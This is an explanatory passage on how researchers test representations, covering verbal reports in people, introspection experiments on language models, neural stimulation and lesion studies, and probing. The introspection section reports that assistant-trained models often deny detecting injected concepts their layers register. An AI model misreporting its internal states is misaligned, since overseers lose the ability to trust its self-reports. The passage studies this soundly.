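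Xie and Zhu suggested that a model could predict many choices from people's earlier choices alone, because many people repeat themselves or follow simple patterns. They found that a model without the task information did almost as well. Liu and Ding changed the instructions, in one case telling Centaur always to give a particular letter. Centaur often still favoured the answers people had given to the original task, although it did best with the real instructions. It therefore seems to use the instructions to some extent, but much of its accuracy may come from regularities that have little to do with how people understand a task.

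Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur by having it complete experiments on its own. When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's actual earlier choices, which keep correcting its predictions. When it had to continue from its own choices instead, its behaviour differed systematically from people's. The specialised models should also be given this demanding test, because running a model forward often reveals faults that are not apparent when it fits the data well.

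Centaur can still help psychologists study representations. They can use it to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and so how much a simpler model misses. Binz and colleagues did this for an experiment in which people chose between two products using experts' ratings. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple model did not, then revised the simple model to combine two strategies, counting the favourable ratings and following the best expert. The revised model predicted the choices about as well as Centaur. Unlike Centaur, it is a specific hypothesis about what people keep track of, which an experimenter could test by changing the number of favourable ratings while keeping the best expert's opinion the same.

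## Using verbal reports as evidence

Participants in Shepard and Metzler's experiment said they had done the task by turning an object in their minds. The strength of such a report as evidence depends on what it describes. "I can see the object turning" describes a current experience. "I lined up the long arms, then checked which way the end bent" describes the steps of a task just done. "I was slow because the object had turned so far" gives a cause, and implies that the person would have been quicker if the object had turned less.

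Reports of experience are the hardest to check, because nobody else can observe the experience. Researchers can compare a person's report of the steps they took in a task with their moves, errors and timing. They can test a person's report of what caused their behaviour by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### When thinking aloud is reliable

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes a model of how people produce these reports. In this model, short-term memory, now more often called working memory, holds the few things a person is attending to, which the person can put into words directly. Some of this information also reaches long-term memory, but it is harder to retrieve from there and easier to confuse with something similar. People cannot report a process that never passes through short-term memory.

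Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to keep track of a carried 3, then 315, and finally 765, and can report each of these. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 and can't say how. Practice can also make steps impossible to report, because the intermediate steps of an automatic skill no longer pass through short-term memory.

The model also predicts which instructions will disturb the task. People can speak their inner speech aloud with almost no extra effort. Describing a mental picture means translating it into words, which may slow them down but shouldn't change what they do. If an experimenter asks for reasons, though, people have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change how they do the task. The procedure that follows from this is fairly simple:

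1. Ask people to say whatever they are thinking while they work, without explaining it.
2. If talking would get in the way, ask what they remember as soon as a single short trial ends. After fifty trials, "How did you do these?" invites a theory.
3. Don't suggest the answer. Anyone can say yes to "Did you use a subgoal?", but a person who mentions a particular subgoal unprompted, and one that fits the problem, has probably remembered it.
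4. Compare the reports with behaviour, and have another group do the task in silence to see whether talking changed it.

Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that what people said during a task was inconsistent with what they did. In it, people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted about 72 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule on only 48 per cent of trials. However, anyone who doesn't know the rule will still choose the right pile half the time. If people know the answer on a proportion k of trials, they should sort correctly on

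k + (1 − k)/2

of them, and for this to equal 0.72, k has to be 0.44. People were therefore stating a correct rule about as often as they knew one. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment in 1963, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

What people leave out is much weaker evidence than what they say, since they may stop talking when a task gets difficult. Thinking aloud also affects performance more than the model predicts. Later experimenters found that it changed people's accuracy at simple addition and at choosing between gambles, so a comparison group that works silently is worth including. Reports collected afterwards are less informative. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who spoke while making a decision said more, and revealed more of the steps, than people who described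 it later.

### The stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people rely on general beliefs about what usually makes people do such things. Their answers are correct when those beliefs happen to be correct.

Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment came about partly by accident, after they had tried and failed to influence shoppers with the smell of clothes. In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

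In another experiment, students read a harrowing passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's theory more directly than the stocking experiment does, because it shows that people could have given the same answers without consulting any memory of their own reactions.

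Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. However, their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

The effect of position also shows up only in the group as a whole. Suppose that 40 per cent of people chose the right-most pair, but only 25 per cent would have done so if position had no effect. Of every 40 people who chose it, at least 15 did so because of its position, but the other 25 might have chosen it anyway and could truthfully deny any influence. Some of the denials must therefore have been wrong, but we can't tell from the experiment which ones.

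Ericsson and Simon replied that the experiments asked for information that had never been in short-term memory. Shoppers never compared their choice with the one they would have made if the stockings had been in a different order, so they had no such comparison to remember. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal. A shopper who says "these felt the finest" may be reporting their judgement correctly without knowing that the position of the stockings produced it. This is a good defence of reports about judgements and steps, but it leaves most of what Nisbett and Wilson said about causes unchallenged.

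### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13 per cent. Counting every sign of detection, including remarks in an interview afterwards, raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

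The explanations people gave for the swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the person had picked a blonde, so they can't have been memories of why the person chose. Others described the original face, so some trace of the real choice survived.

People may notice something without reporting it. According to the British Psychological Society, Johansson said that the interviews had ruled out people being afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and swapped the picture on 8 of 30 trials. People objected to 56 per cent of the swaps. Once the researchers had explained the trick, people could pick out 83 per cent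 of the swaps they had let pass, while wrongly picking out only about 3 per cent of the other trials. Their pupils had also widened more after these unreported swaps than after ordinary trials. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

The evidence was weaker in a second experiment with faces, where people later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Neither experiment used sleight of hand, and both gave people five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice, so they don't show how many people noticed a swap in 2005. But the 13 per cent figure is probably too low. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 per cent of adolescents detected a swap at the time, but more than half did when asked afterwards.

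If Grassi and colleagues are right, people know more about their choices than the original experiment suggested, but their explanations are no more trustworthy. Eight of the ten people who never objected to the swap said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they knew they hadn't chosen. People can give a fluent, confident reason for a choice they never made, whether or not they notice the swap.

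### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when they can see the possible influences. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the nearby traffic. Afterwards, people rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers separately estimated the weights by fitting models to the choices, then correlated the stated and fitted weights for each person.

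| Experiment | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used only one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the second column shows that they don't account for most of the accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson would ask whether an outsider could have done as well. To find out, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer and paid them to work out the weights. The people who had made the choices were clearly more accurate, with average correlations 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They must have been using something besides common beliefs and the choices themselves, and direct introspection is a plausible candidate.

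Most experts had expected lower correlations. Of 147 decision scientists who predicted the average correlation for homes, only three guessed as high as 0.80, and the average guess was 0.44. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing.

The results are compatible with the stockings experiment. Morris's participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and the attributes were on the screen. By Ericsson and Simon's account, these are good conditions for an accurate report. Position was not one of the nine attributes, so someone could have reported all nine weights perfectly and still not known that they favoured the home on the right.

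An accurate report of this kind can help researchers choose between models. Suppose a model using only the rent and a model using all nine attributes fit someone's choices equally well. If the person says they looked only at the rent, that is a good reason to prefer the simpler model.

But a verbal report can't reveal the format of the representation. A person who gives size twice the weight of the kitchen when choosing a home might picture each home or keep a list of scores, and would make the same choices and report the same weights either way. Anderson's argument applies here because a verbal report is one more response for a rival model to match. This is why the experience of rotating an imagined object or scanning an imagined map did not settle the dispute over imagery.

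### Asking language models about their own states

*Self-Interpretability* (2025) suggests that researchers can also find out what drives a language model's decisions by asking it. But these models learn from human writing, in which people often describe their thoughts and feelings, so a model can produce a convincing account of its own thinking whether or not that account matches anything inside it. Even a correct answer may come straight from training, as when a model describes itself as a transformer, the type of network that most language models use.

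Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this problem by putting a known state into the model and asking about it. (The results first appeared in October 2025, with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025).) For example, to find a pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, when it was asked about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

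An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent and affirmative, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model can also infer the injection from words it has already produced. With some injections at later layers, for example, the model denied detecting anything, used the injected word in an odd place, and then changed its answer.

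Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below 3 per cent. Lindsey also checked whether the injected patterns simply made the model more likely to say yes, and found that they did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose usual answer was no.

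Human studies have no comparable check. Johansson and colleagues knew which face a person had pointed to, but not why, and Morris and colleagues had to estimate the weights from a model that might be wrong. Lindsey knew which concept he had injected, where and how strongly, and could repeat the conversation without the injection. Because he picked the concepts at random, the language model could not have identified the injected one from human writing alone.

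The check covers only part of the answer. When the model added that an injected thought felt "overly intense", Lindsey had nothing to compare this with, and he thinks such details may be inventions. Injections also do not show how well a model reports the states it has in ordinary use. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected one.

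### What the models detect

Several groups have since repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that these models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Nisbett and Wilson described something similar in people, who give a plausible answer when they lack the information.

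Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, point out that naming the injected concept is less interesting than detecting the injection. Pushing a model's later layers towards "bread" unsurprisingly makes it produce the word "bread". To answer correctly whether a concept was injected, the model has to use some sign that its activations don't fit the conversation. They tested Google's Gemma 3 before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and again after removing the internal direction responsible for refusing requests. The last two columns of the table give the probability of an injection given the model's answer, calculated from the rates in these tests and assuming that half of all trials have an injection.

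| Version of Gemma 3 | Yes, with injection | Yes, without injection | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | about 40% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| After assistant training | 11% | 0% | about 100% | 47% |
| With refusal removed | 64% | 7% | 90% | 28% |

Before assistant training, the model's answers provide no evidence of whether there was an injection. After training, a yes is very strong evidence of an injection, but a no hardly changes the odds. Removing refusal makes the denials much more informative, which suggests that the trained model often answers no even when it has the relevant information.

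Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found much the same in a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. The model nearly always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its middle layers carried clear signs of the injection. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and the ones it named rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. If the nine were equally common, their entropy was 3.17 bits, so the sensitivity of the model's answers rose from 0.19 to 0.33, and the answers still lacked two-thirds of the information about which concept had been injected.

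These rates depend heavily on the prompt and on training, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments and did best, but among the others, capability did not strongly predict success.

Macar's team also traced how detection works in Gemma. By default, some features in the later layers push the model towards answering no. Injected concepts activate features in earlier layers, which suppress those later features. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which helps to explain how a model can detect an injection but wrongly guess that the concept is "apple".

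In philosophy, a higher-order representation is a representation of another representation. A model would need one to represent that it has a thought about bread. According to Sprevak and Fallon, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in a 2026 paper that there is prima facie but inconclusive evidence that language models have such representations. That seems right for injected thoughts. The features that suppress the answer "no" might represent that a thought is out of place. But Krakauer and Ramsey could call them causal mediators, like the current in a doorbell, since they respond to a disturbance and change the answer. Lindsey says that his experiments give only indirect evidence on this point.

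The case would be stronger if a model used information about its earlier states for something besides answering questions about injections. Another of Lindsey's experiments, which resembles choice blindness, comes close to showing this. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended and sometimes gave a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not just on the text. But this effect was strongest at an earlier layer than the detection of injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

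## Testing by intervention whether the brain uses the activity

Lindsey could change a language model's activations and see whether its answers changed. Neuroscientists can do much the same in animals, but this is difficult, so they often look first for a statistical link between activity and behaviour. Such links are easy to misread because activity can predict an animal's behaviour without contributing to it.

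### Activity that predicts choices

One approach is to compare correct and incorrect trials. In 2007, Williams and colleagues scanned people who were sorting objects into three categories of shape. The researchers could decode the category from the lateral occipital cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, when people answered correctly but not when they made mistakes. In early visual cortex, decoding worked about equally well on correct and incorrect trials. The researchers concluded that people's answers depended on the pattern in the lateral occipital cortex, and that the pattern in early visual cortex carried information people did not use for the task.

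The conclusion about early visual cortex is weaker than the one about the lateral occipital cortex. If early areas supply the shape information and mistakes arise later, early activity should distinguish the shapes equally well on correct and incorrect trials. As *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* points out, V1 sends its output mainly to other visual areas, so researchers should test whether it drives those areas rather than whether it predicts a button press. The article also questions the conclusion about the lateral occipital cortex, because the decoder combined signals from the whole area and it is unclear which part of the brain could do the same.

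People make more mistakes with difficult pictures, so correct and incorrect trials may differ in the stimulus. To avoid this, researchers can repeat the same stimulus and check whether variation in the neural response predicts the choice. They usually report a choice probability, which is the probability that a neuron fired more on a trial where the animal chose the neuron's preferred stimulus than on a trial with the same stimulus where it chose the alternative. A value of 0.5 is chance. Pohl and colleagues describe a version that uses a picture of a transparent rotating cylinder, which seems to turn one way and then the other although the picture stays the same. Activity in MT, the motion area also called V5, predicted which direction of rotation monkeys would report.

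A neural response can carry information about a feature and also predict behaviour without that information being used to produce the behaviour. Suppose someone eats apples whenever they are hungry, ripe or not, and an electrode picks up two cells, one that fires for ripe apples and one that fires when the person is hungry. Together, the cells' activity perfectly predicts both ripeness and eating, but the information about ripeness has nothing to do with the eating. Intersection information, a measure designed for this problem, counts only the information about the feature that appears in both the response and the behaviour, so it is zero for these two cells.

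### How a common cause imitates use

An area that merely receives a copy of a ripeness signal can pass all of these tests, even though silencing the copy would not change any choices. Suppose half of 100 apples are ripe, the original signal correctly classifies 80 of them, and the person eats an apple whenever that signal indicates ripeness. The copy is then right on exactly the trials where the person chooses correctly. Among the ripe apples, it predicts which the person will eat, so its choice probability is 1. Its intersection information is 0.28 bits, which is all the information it carries about ripeness.

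A stronger correlation with the choice does not mean a larger contribution to it. Suppose an animal decides by adding up the activity of 100 neurons with equal weights and independent noise. Each neuron's correlation with the total is 1/√100, or 0.1. If the noise is bell-shaped, each neuron has a choice probability of about 0.545, although the 100 neurons together determine the choice completely. A cell that only receives the total after the decision would have a choice probability of 1. Real neurons share some of their noise, which changes these numbers, but we should still expect a low choice probability from a neuron that is one of many contributors.

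Common causes other than a copied signal can also link a neuron's activity to behaviour. A lapse of attention might weaken the response to a picture and make a mistake more likely. A planned movement or a recent reward might affect both the neuron and the choice. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* raises the possibility that choice probabilities also reflect signals from later areas, in which case the decision affects the neuron and not the other way round.

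Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, found a signal that predicted choices even when the local neurons could not have influenced them. They recorded from visual area MT in two macaques judging motion and from visual area V4 in two macaques judging shapes. They then injected muscimol, a drug that stops nearby neurons from firing. The local field potential, a summed voltage that partly reflects input from elsewhere, persists under the drug. The power of its fluctuations at 30 to 70 cycles per second had an average choice probability of 0.526 before the injection and 0.521 with the neurons silent, so this signal probably arrived from other areas.

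The choice probability of faster fluctuations, at 70 to 150 cycles per second, fell from 0.521 to 0.501. Hou and colleagues consider this consistent with the fluctuations having a causal role. But fluctuations at these frequencies closely follow local firing, so silencing the neurons might have removed them even if they had never affected a choice. The animals also became worse at both tasks, which is better evidence that the areas themselves contribute.

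### Stimulating and damaging MT

In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) added to the activity in MT to test whether monkeys use it. MT suits this experiment because more than 90 per cent of its neurons are selective for the direction of motion, and neighbouring neurons tend to prefer similar directions. A weak current can therefore excite a small group with roughly the same preference.

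On each trial, the monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while dots appeared in the part of the visual field covered by the neurons at the electrode. Some of the dots moved together, either in the neurons' preferred direction or in the opposite one, and the rest appeared at random positions. The monkey then looked at one of two lights to report the direction. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamps through the electrode while the dots were visible. According to *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), monkeys got a reward only for reporting the dots' direction correctly, with or without the current, so they had no incentive to learn to follow the current.

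Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, report results from 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation had a significant effect at 30 of them, where about three would be expected by chance. At 29 of the 30, it made the monkey choose the preferred direction more often. If each effect had been equally likely to go either way, at least 29 of the 30 would favour the preferred direction only about once in 35 million attempts.

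The researchers measured the current's effect by how many extra moving dots would have changed the monkeys' choices by the same amount. They could not measure how many degrees the perceived direction shifted, because the monkeys chose between two opposite directions. In two examples, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7 and 20.1 per cent of the dots to the motion in the preferred direction. In the stronger case, when 10 per cent of the dots moved opposite to the preferred direction, the monkey chose roughly as it normally would if 10 per cent had moved in the preferred direction.

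Several checks suggest that the current changed a signal about motion. In one experiment, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart that preferred opposite directions of motion pushed choices in opposite directions. The effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. The required eye movements varied widely between sites and had no consistent relation to the preferred direction of motion, so the current was probably not just triggering an eye movement.

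Damage to MT provides further evidence that the brain uses its activity to judge motion. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed a small part of the area on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction in the opposite half of the visual field. The damage did not affect its performance in the other half or its ability to judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes. With daily practice, the monkey recovered within a week. In another monkey, destroying all of MT on one side caused a permanent deficit, though a smaller one than in the first week, so other pathways can partly compensate for the loss.

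Stimulation also lets researchers produce candidate misrepresentations on demand. If the stimulated activity represents "motion in this direction", it is false when the dots are moving the other way, and the monkey acts on the mistake. With pareidolia in the face area, researchers had to wait for a picture that might cause a misrepresentation, and then argue about whether it had.

### The lateral intraparietal area

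Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex, look even more like the basis of these decisions. In the motion task, their firing gradually rises when the evidence favours looking at a target in their part of the visual field, and rises faster when the motion is stronger. One would expect this of neurons that accumulate evidence until the animal can decide. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each with muscimol.

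| Katz and colleagues' results | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did, but the monkeys could do the task without LIP. The result does not rule out a small effect. By a rough calculation from the reported test statistic, a loss of up to about 9 per cent would fit the data, which is still far smaller than the loss for MT.

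A failed injection can't explain the result, because electrode recordings confirmed that the LIP neurons had stopped firing. The injections also changed behaviour in a separate task. When monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets for a reward, they chose the target on the affected side about 9 per cent less often than before, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

Katz and colleagues considered several ways LIP might still contribute to motion decisions. Other areas might have compensated quickly for its loss. The researchers found no sign of gradual recovery within or across sessions, and silencing LIP had no clear effect even when both targets were on the affected side, where the other hemisphere should have helped less. Several areas might also do the same job all the time, so losing one makes little difference. Or LIP might matter more in a different task,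 such as one that places the moving dots themselves in the affected part of the visual field.

Earlier stimulation results had suggested that the brain does use LIP activity to make these choices. Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) found that stimulating LIP made monkeys choose the target in the stimulated neurons' part of the visual field more often and more quickly, and choose the opposite target more slowly. Katz and colleagues replied that the current could have excited areas connected to LIP, and that the effects could have explanations other than the accumulation of evidence.

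Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found strong evidence of compensation. They first mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as Katz's team had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four chose the target on the affected side less often than before.

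The bias then faded, usually within about 500 trials, although the neurons stayed silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it also weakened from one session to the next. Two of the monkeys still strongly preferred treats on the unaffected side when tested at the end of a session. They had apparently learned to do the decision task without that part of LIP rather than recovering more generally.

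These results show that LIP can affect such decisions, even if animals can learn to manage without it. They don't show as clearly whether LIP accumulates evidence. The main effect was a bias against one side, which a loss of attention to that side might also produce. But the intervention affected only one hemisphere, so Jeurissen and colleagues would also expect a bias if LIP does accumulate evidence. They suspect that Katz's team silenced too few of the relevant neurons, and that the highly visible moving elements in its display gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time.

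It is also unclear whether the brain uses the number signals that Castaldi and others measured in parietal cortex. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports a test in monkeys that does not support a special role for that region in judging number. The paper suggests that monkey neurons tuned to number may belong to a general system for making whatever distinction the animal currently needs. The LIP experiments are a reason for caution about treating this negative result as final, but the evidence that the brain uses these number signals is much weaker than the evidence that it uses motion signals in MT.

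### Stimulating chosen cells with light

An electrode excites whatever cells and fibres are near its tip. Optogenetics gives researchers more control. They make neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those neurons on or off with light. If the beam is focused enough, they can activate only the individual cells that gave the right responses in earlier recordings.

In 2019, Marshel and colleagues trained mice to distinguish two orientations of stripes, then activated neurons in their visual cortex that were selective for one orientation. The mice responded as they had learned to respond to stripes at that orientation. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's recordings of place cells could not show whether the cells' activity affects behaviour. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues tested this by activating place cells in mice performing a spatial memory task in virtual reality. Activating a small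 number of cells that represented a relevant location was enough to bias the animals' behaviour.

Stimulating chosen cells can activate others too. In Marshel's experiment, activating enough neurons with the same orientation preference set off many others with similar preferences. Stimulating the chosen cells caused the behaviour, but the mice may have been responding to the larger pattern. When neurons are switched off with light, the brain may still compensate. Jeurissen and colleagues cite an experiment in which monkeys compensated for the suppression of MT neurons within a single trial.

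### What interventions can get wrong

Artificial stimulation often produces activity that the brain would never produce on its own. Cicmil and Krug report that when experimenters raised the current in MT from 10 to 80 microamps, the bias towards the preferred direction disappeared and the monkeys became worse at the task. The stronger current probably excited neurons with many different preferences at once. Monkeys also need thousands of training trials before they can reliably detect weak stimulation of visual areas beyond V1 when no picture is shown. If stimulation has no effect, the reason may be that later areas cannot interpret the pattern it produced.

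Stimulating the human face area and its surroundings has produced mixed results. In one study of patients with epilepsy, stimulation caused face-related hallucinations or interfered with naming familiar faces at two-thirds of the face-selective sites. In another, stimulating the face area either had no effect or made patients see a simple spot of light. The results may differ because both studies used electrodes on the surface of the brain, which excite a large and poorly controlled volume of tissue, and the patients' brains may also have differed.

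Silencing an area can also mislead, because it may temporarily disrupt other areas that depend on its input, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. A deficit therefore need not mean that the silenced area itself performed the impaired function. Testing soon after the intervention reduces the risk that the animal will recover before a deficit is detected, but it increases the risk of mistaking diaschisis for the loss of the silenced area's own function.

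A negative result is more informative when the same method works in a closely related task. Many MT neurons are tuned to depth as well as motion. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating depth-selective sites biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth, but not of fine differences between a patch and its surroundings. Some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance in the fine task. Since stimulation affected judgements of large differences, its lack of effect on fine ones is good evidence that the monkeys did not rely on those neurons for fine depth, even though a decoder could have used them.

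Interventions also differ in how much they reveal about the vehicle. A lesion removes the neurons' firing rates, the timing of their spikes and the pattern across the population together, so researchers cannot tell from a deficit which of these carried the information. They can learn more by changing one aspect at a time. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* describes an experiment that applied magnetic pulses to the same part of people's brains at different frequencies. Faster pulses favoured the perception of small details and slower pulses that of the overall shape, which suggests that timing matters there.

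### The Donkey Kong transistor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried lesions on a system that engineers already understand completely. They accurately simulated the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console, removed the transistors one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

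Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games, including some transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong and others whose removal stopped only Space Invaders. A neuroscientist who found such a pattern in a brain would be tempted to conclude that it had an area specialized for Donkey Kong.

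But no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Each does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs a particular step of this addition to start. Removing a transistor that performs the step will then stop only Donkey Kong, although the transistor just helps to add numbers. If a fourth game needed the same step, the transistor would no longer appear specialised.

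This is a reason to interpret any selective deficit cautiously. When damage to MT impairs judgements of moving dots but spares judgements of stationary stripes, the damaged neurons might perform some general operation that only the motion task happened to require. Jonas and Kording suggest that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since even a simple task requires an animal to see, remember, decide and move.

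The case for MT is still stronger than the case for a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording only removed parts and noted what stopped working. Salzman and colleagues used each site's recorded preference to predict which way stimulation would push the monkey's choice, and they were right at 29 of the 30 sites where stimulation had a significant effect. If MT only supplied some general operation, it might still be necessary for the task, but we would have no reason to expect stimulation to favour upward motion at one site and downward motion at another.

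### What a successful intervention leaves open

If changing the activity changes behaviour in the predicted direction, the brain almost certainly uses that activity or something the activity directly affects. Such a result meets part of several standards for representation, though Krakauer and Ramsey could still call the activity a causal mediator rather than a representation. The result also helps to narrow down what the activity represents. The monkeys in the MT experiments earned rewards for reporting the direction of motion, so if neural activity can acquire its function through learning, as some theories hold, there is a good case that the activity represents direction in that task.

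The same result may fit other accounts of what the activity represents. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* (2022) describes a site in MSTd, an area close to MT, that responded to both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating the site produced more "clockwise" answers when the monkey had to judge rotation and more "rightward" answers when it had to judge sideways motion. The activity might represent clockwise rotation, rightward motion, or some pattern common to both, with later areas using it differently depending on the task. An experimenter who had tried only one of the tasks would have had no reason to doubt that the activity represented the kind of motion judged in that task.

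Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which monkeys judged whether pictures showed faces. Stimulating face-selective sites in the inferior temporal cortex made them answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at more selective sites. But stimulation would have much the same effect if the activity represented an eye-like part rather than a face, as Sharma's recordings might suggest, because things with eyes usually have faces. Asking monkeys to distinguish isolated eyes from faces with the eyes covered would separate these possibilities better, since stimulation should favour "eyes" if the activity represents an eye-like part and "face" if it represents a face.

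## Probing trained neural networks for concepts

Researchers often look for concepts in artificial neural networks with probes, which are decoders trained on a network's activations. Probing has many of the same pitfalls as decoding brain scans, but researchers can check for several of them much more directly because they can read every unit exactly, for any input, as often as they like. Neuroscientists, by contrast, can record only a small fraction of a monkey's neurons, and when they stimulate a chosen few, they often excite others.

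### Fitting a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer in turn updates these lists, drawing on other tokens in the text. The list for one token after one layer is an activation vector, h. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, and each of its vectors contains 2,560 numbers.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, used this model to look for information about whether a statement is coherent. Lee wrote 17 families of five sentences. Each family has a contradiction, paradox or similar puzzle, three rewordings of it, and a coherent sentence on much the same topic. In one family, the contradiction is a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the coherent sentence describes a square drawn inside a circle. Lee saved the vector of each prompt's last token after every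 layer, just before the model began its answer. A separate probe for each layer then estimated the probability that the sentence was coherent:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the 2,560 numbers, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

Lee kept each family together when splitting the data, so no probe was tested on a rewording of a puzzle it had trained on. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on coherent and incoherent sentences) was at chance, 0.50, before the first layer and peaked at 0.79 after layer 18. A classifier given only the number of tokens reached 0.54, and classifiers given the words or short strings of letters reached at most 0.52. The model's layers apparently made something about coherence much easier to read out than it was from the text.

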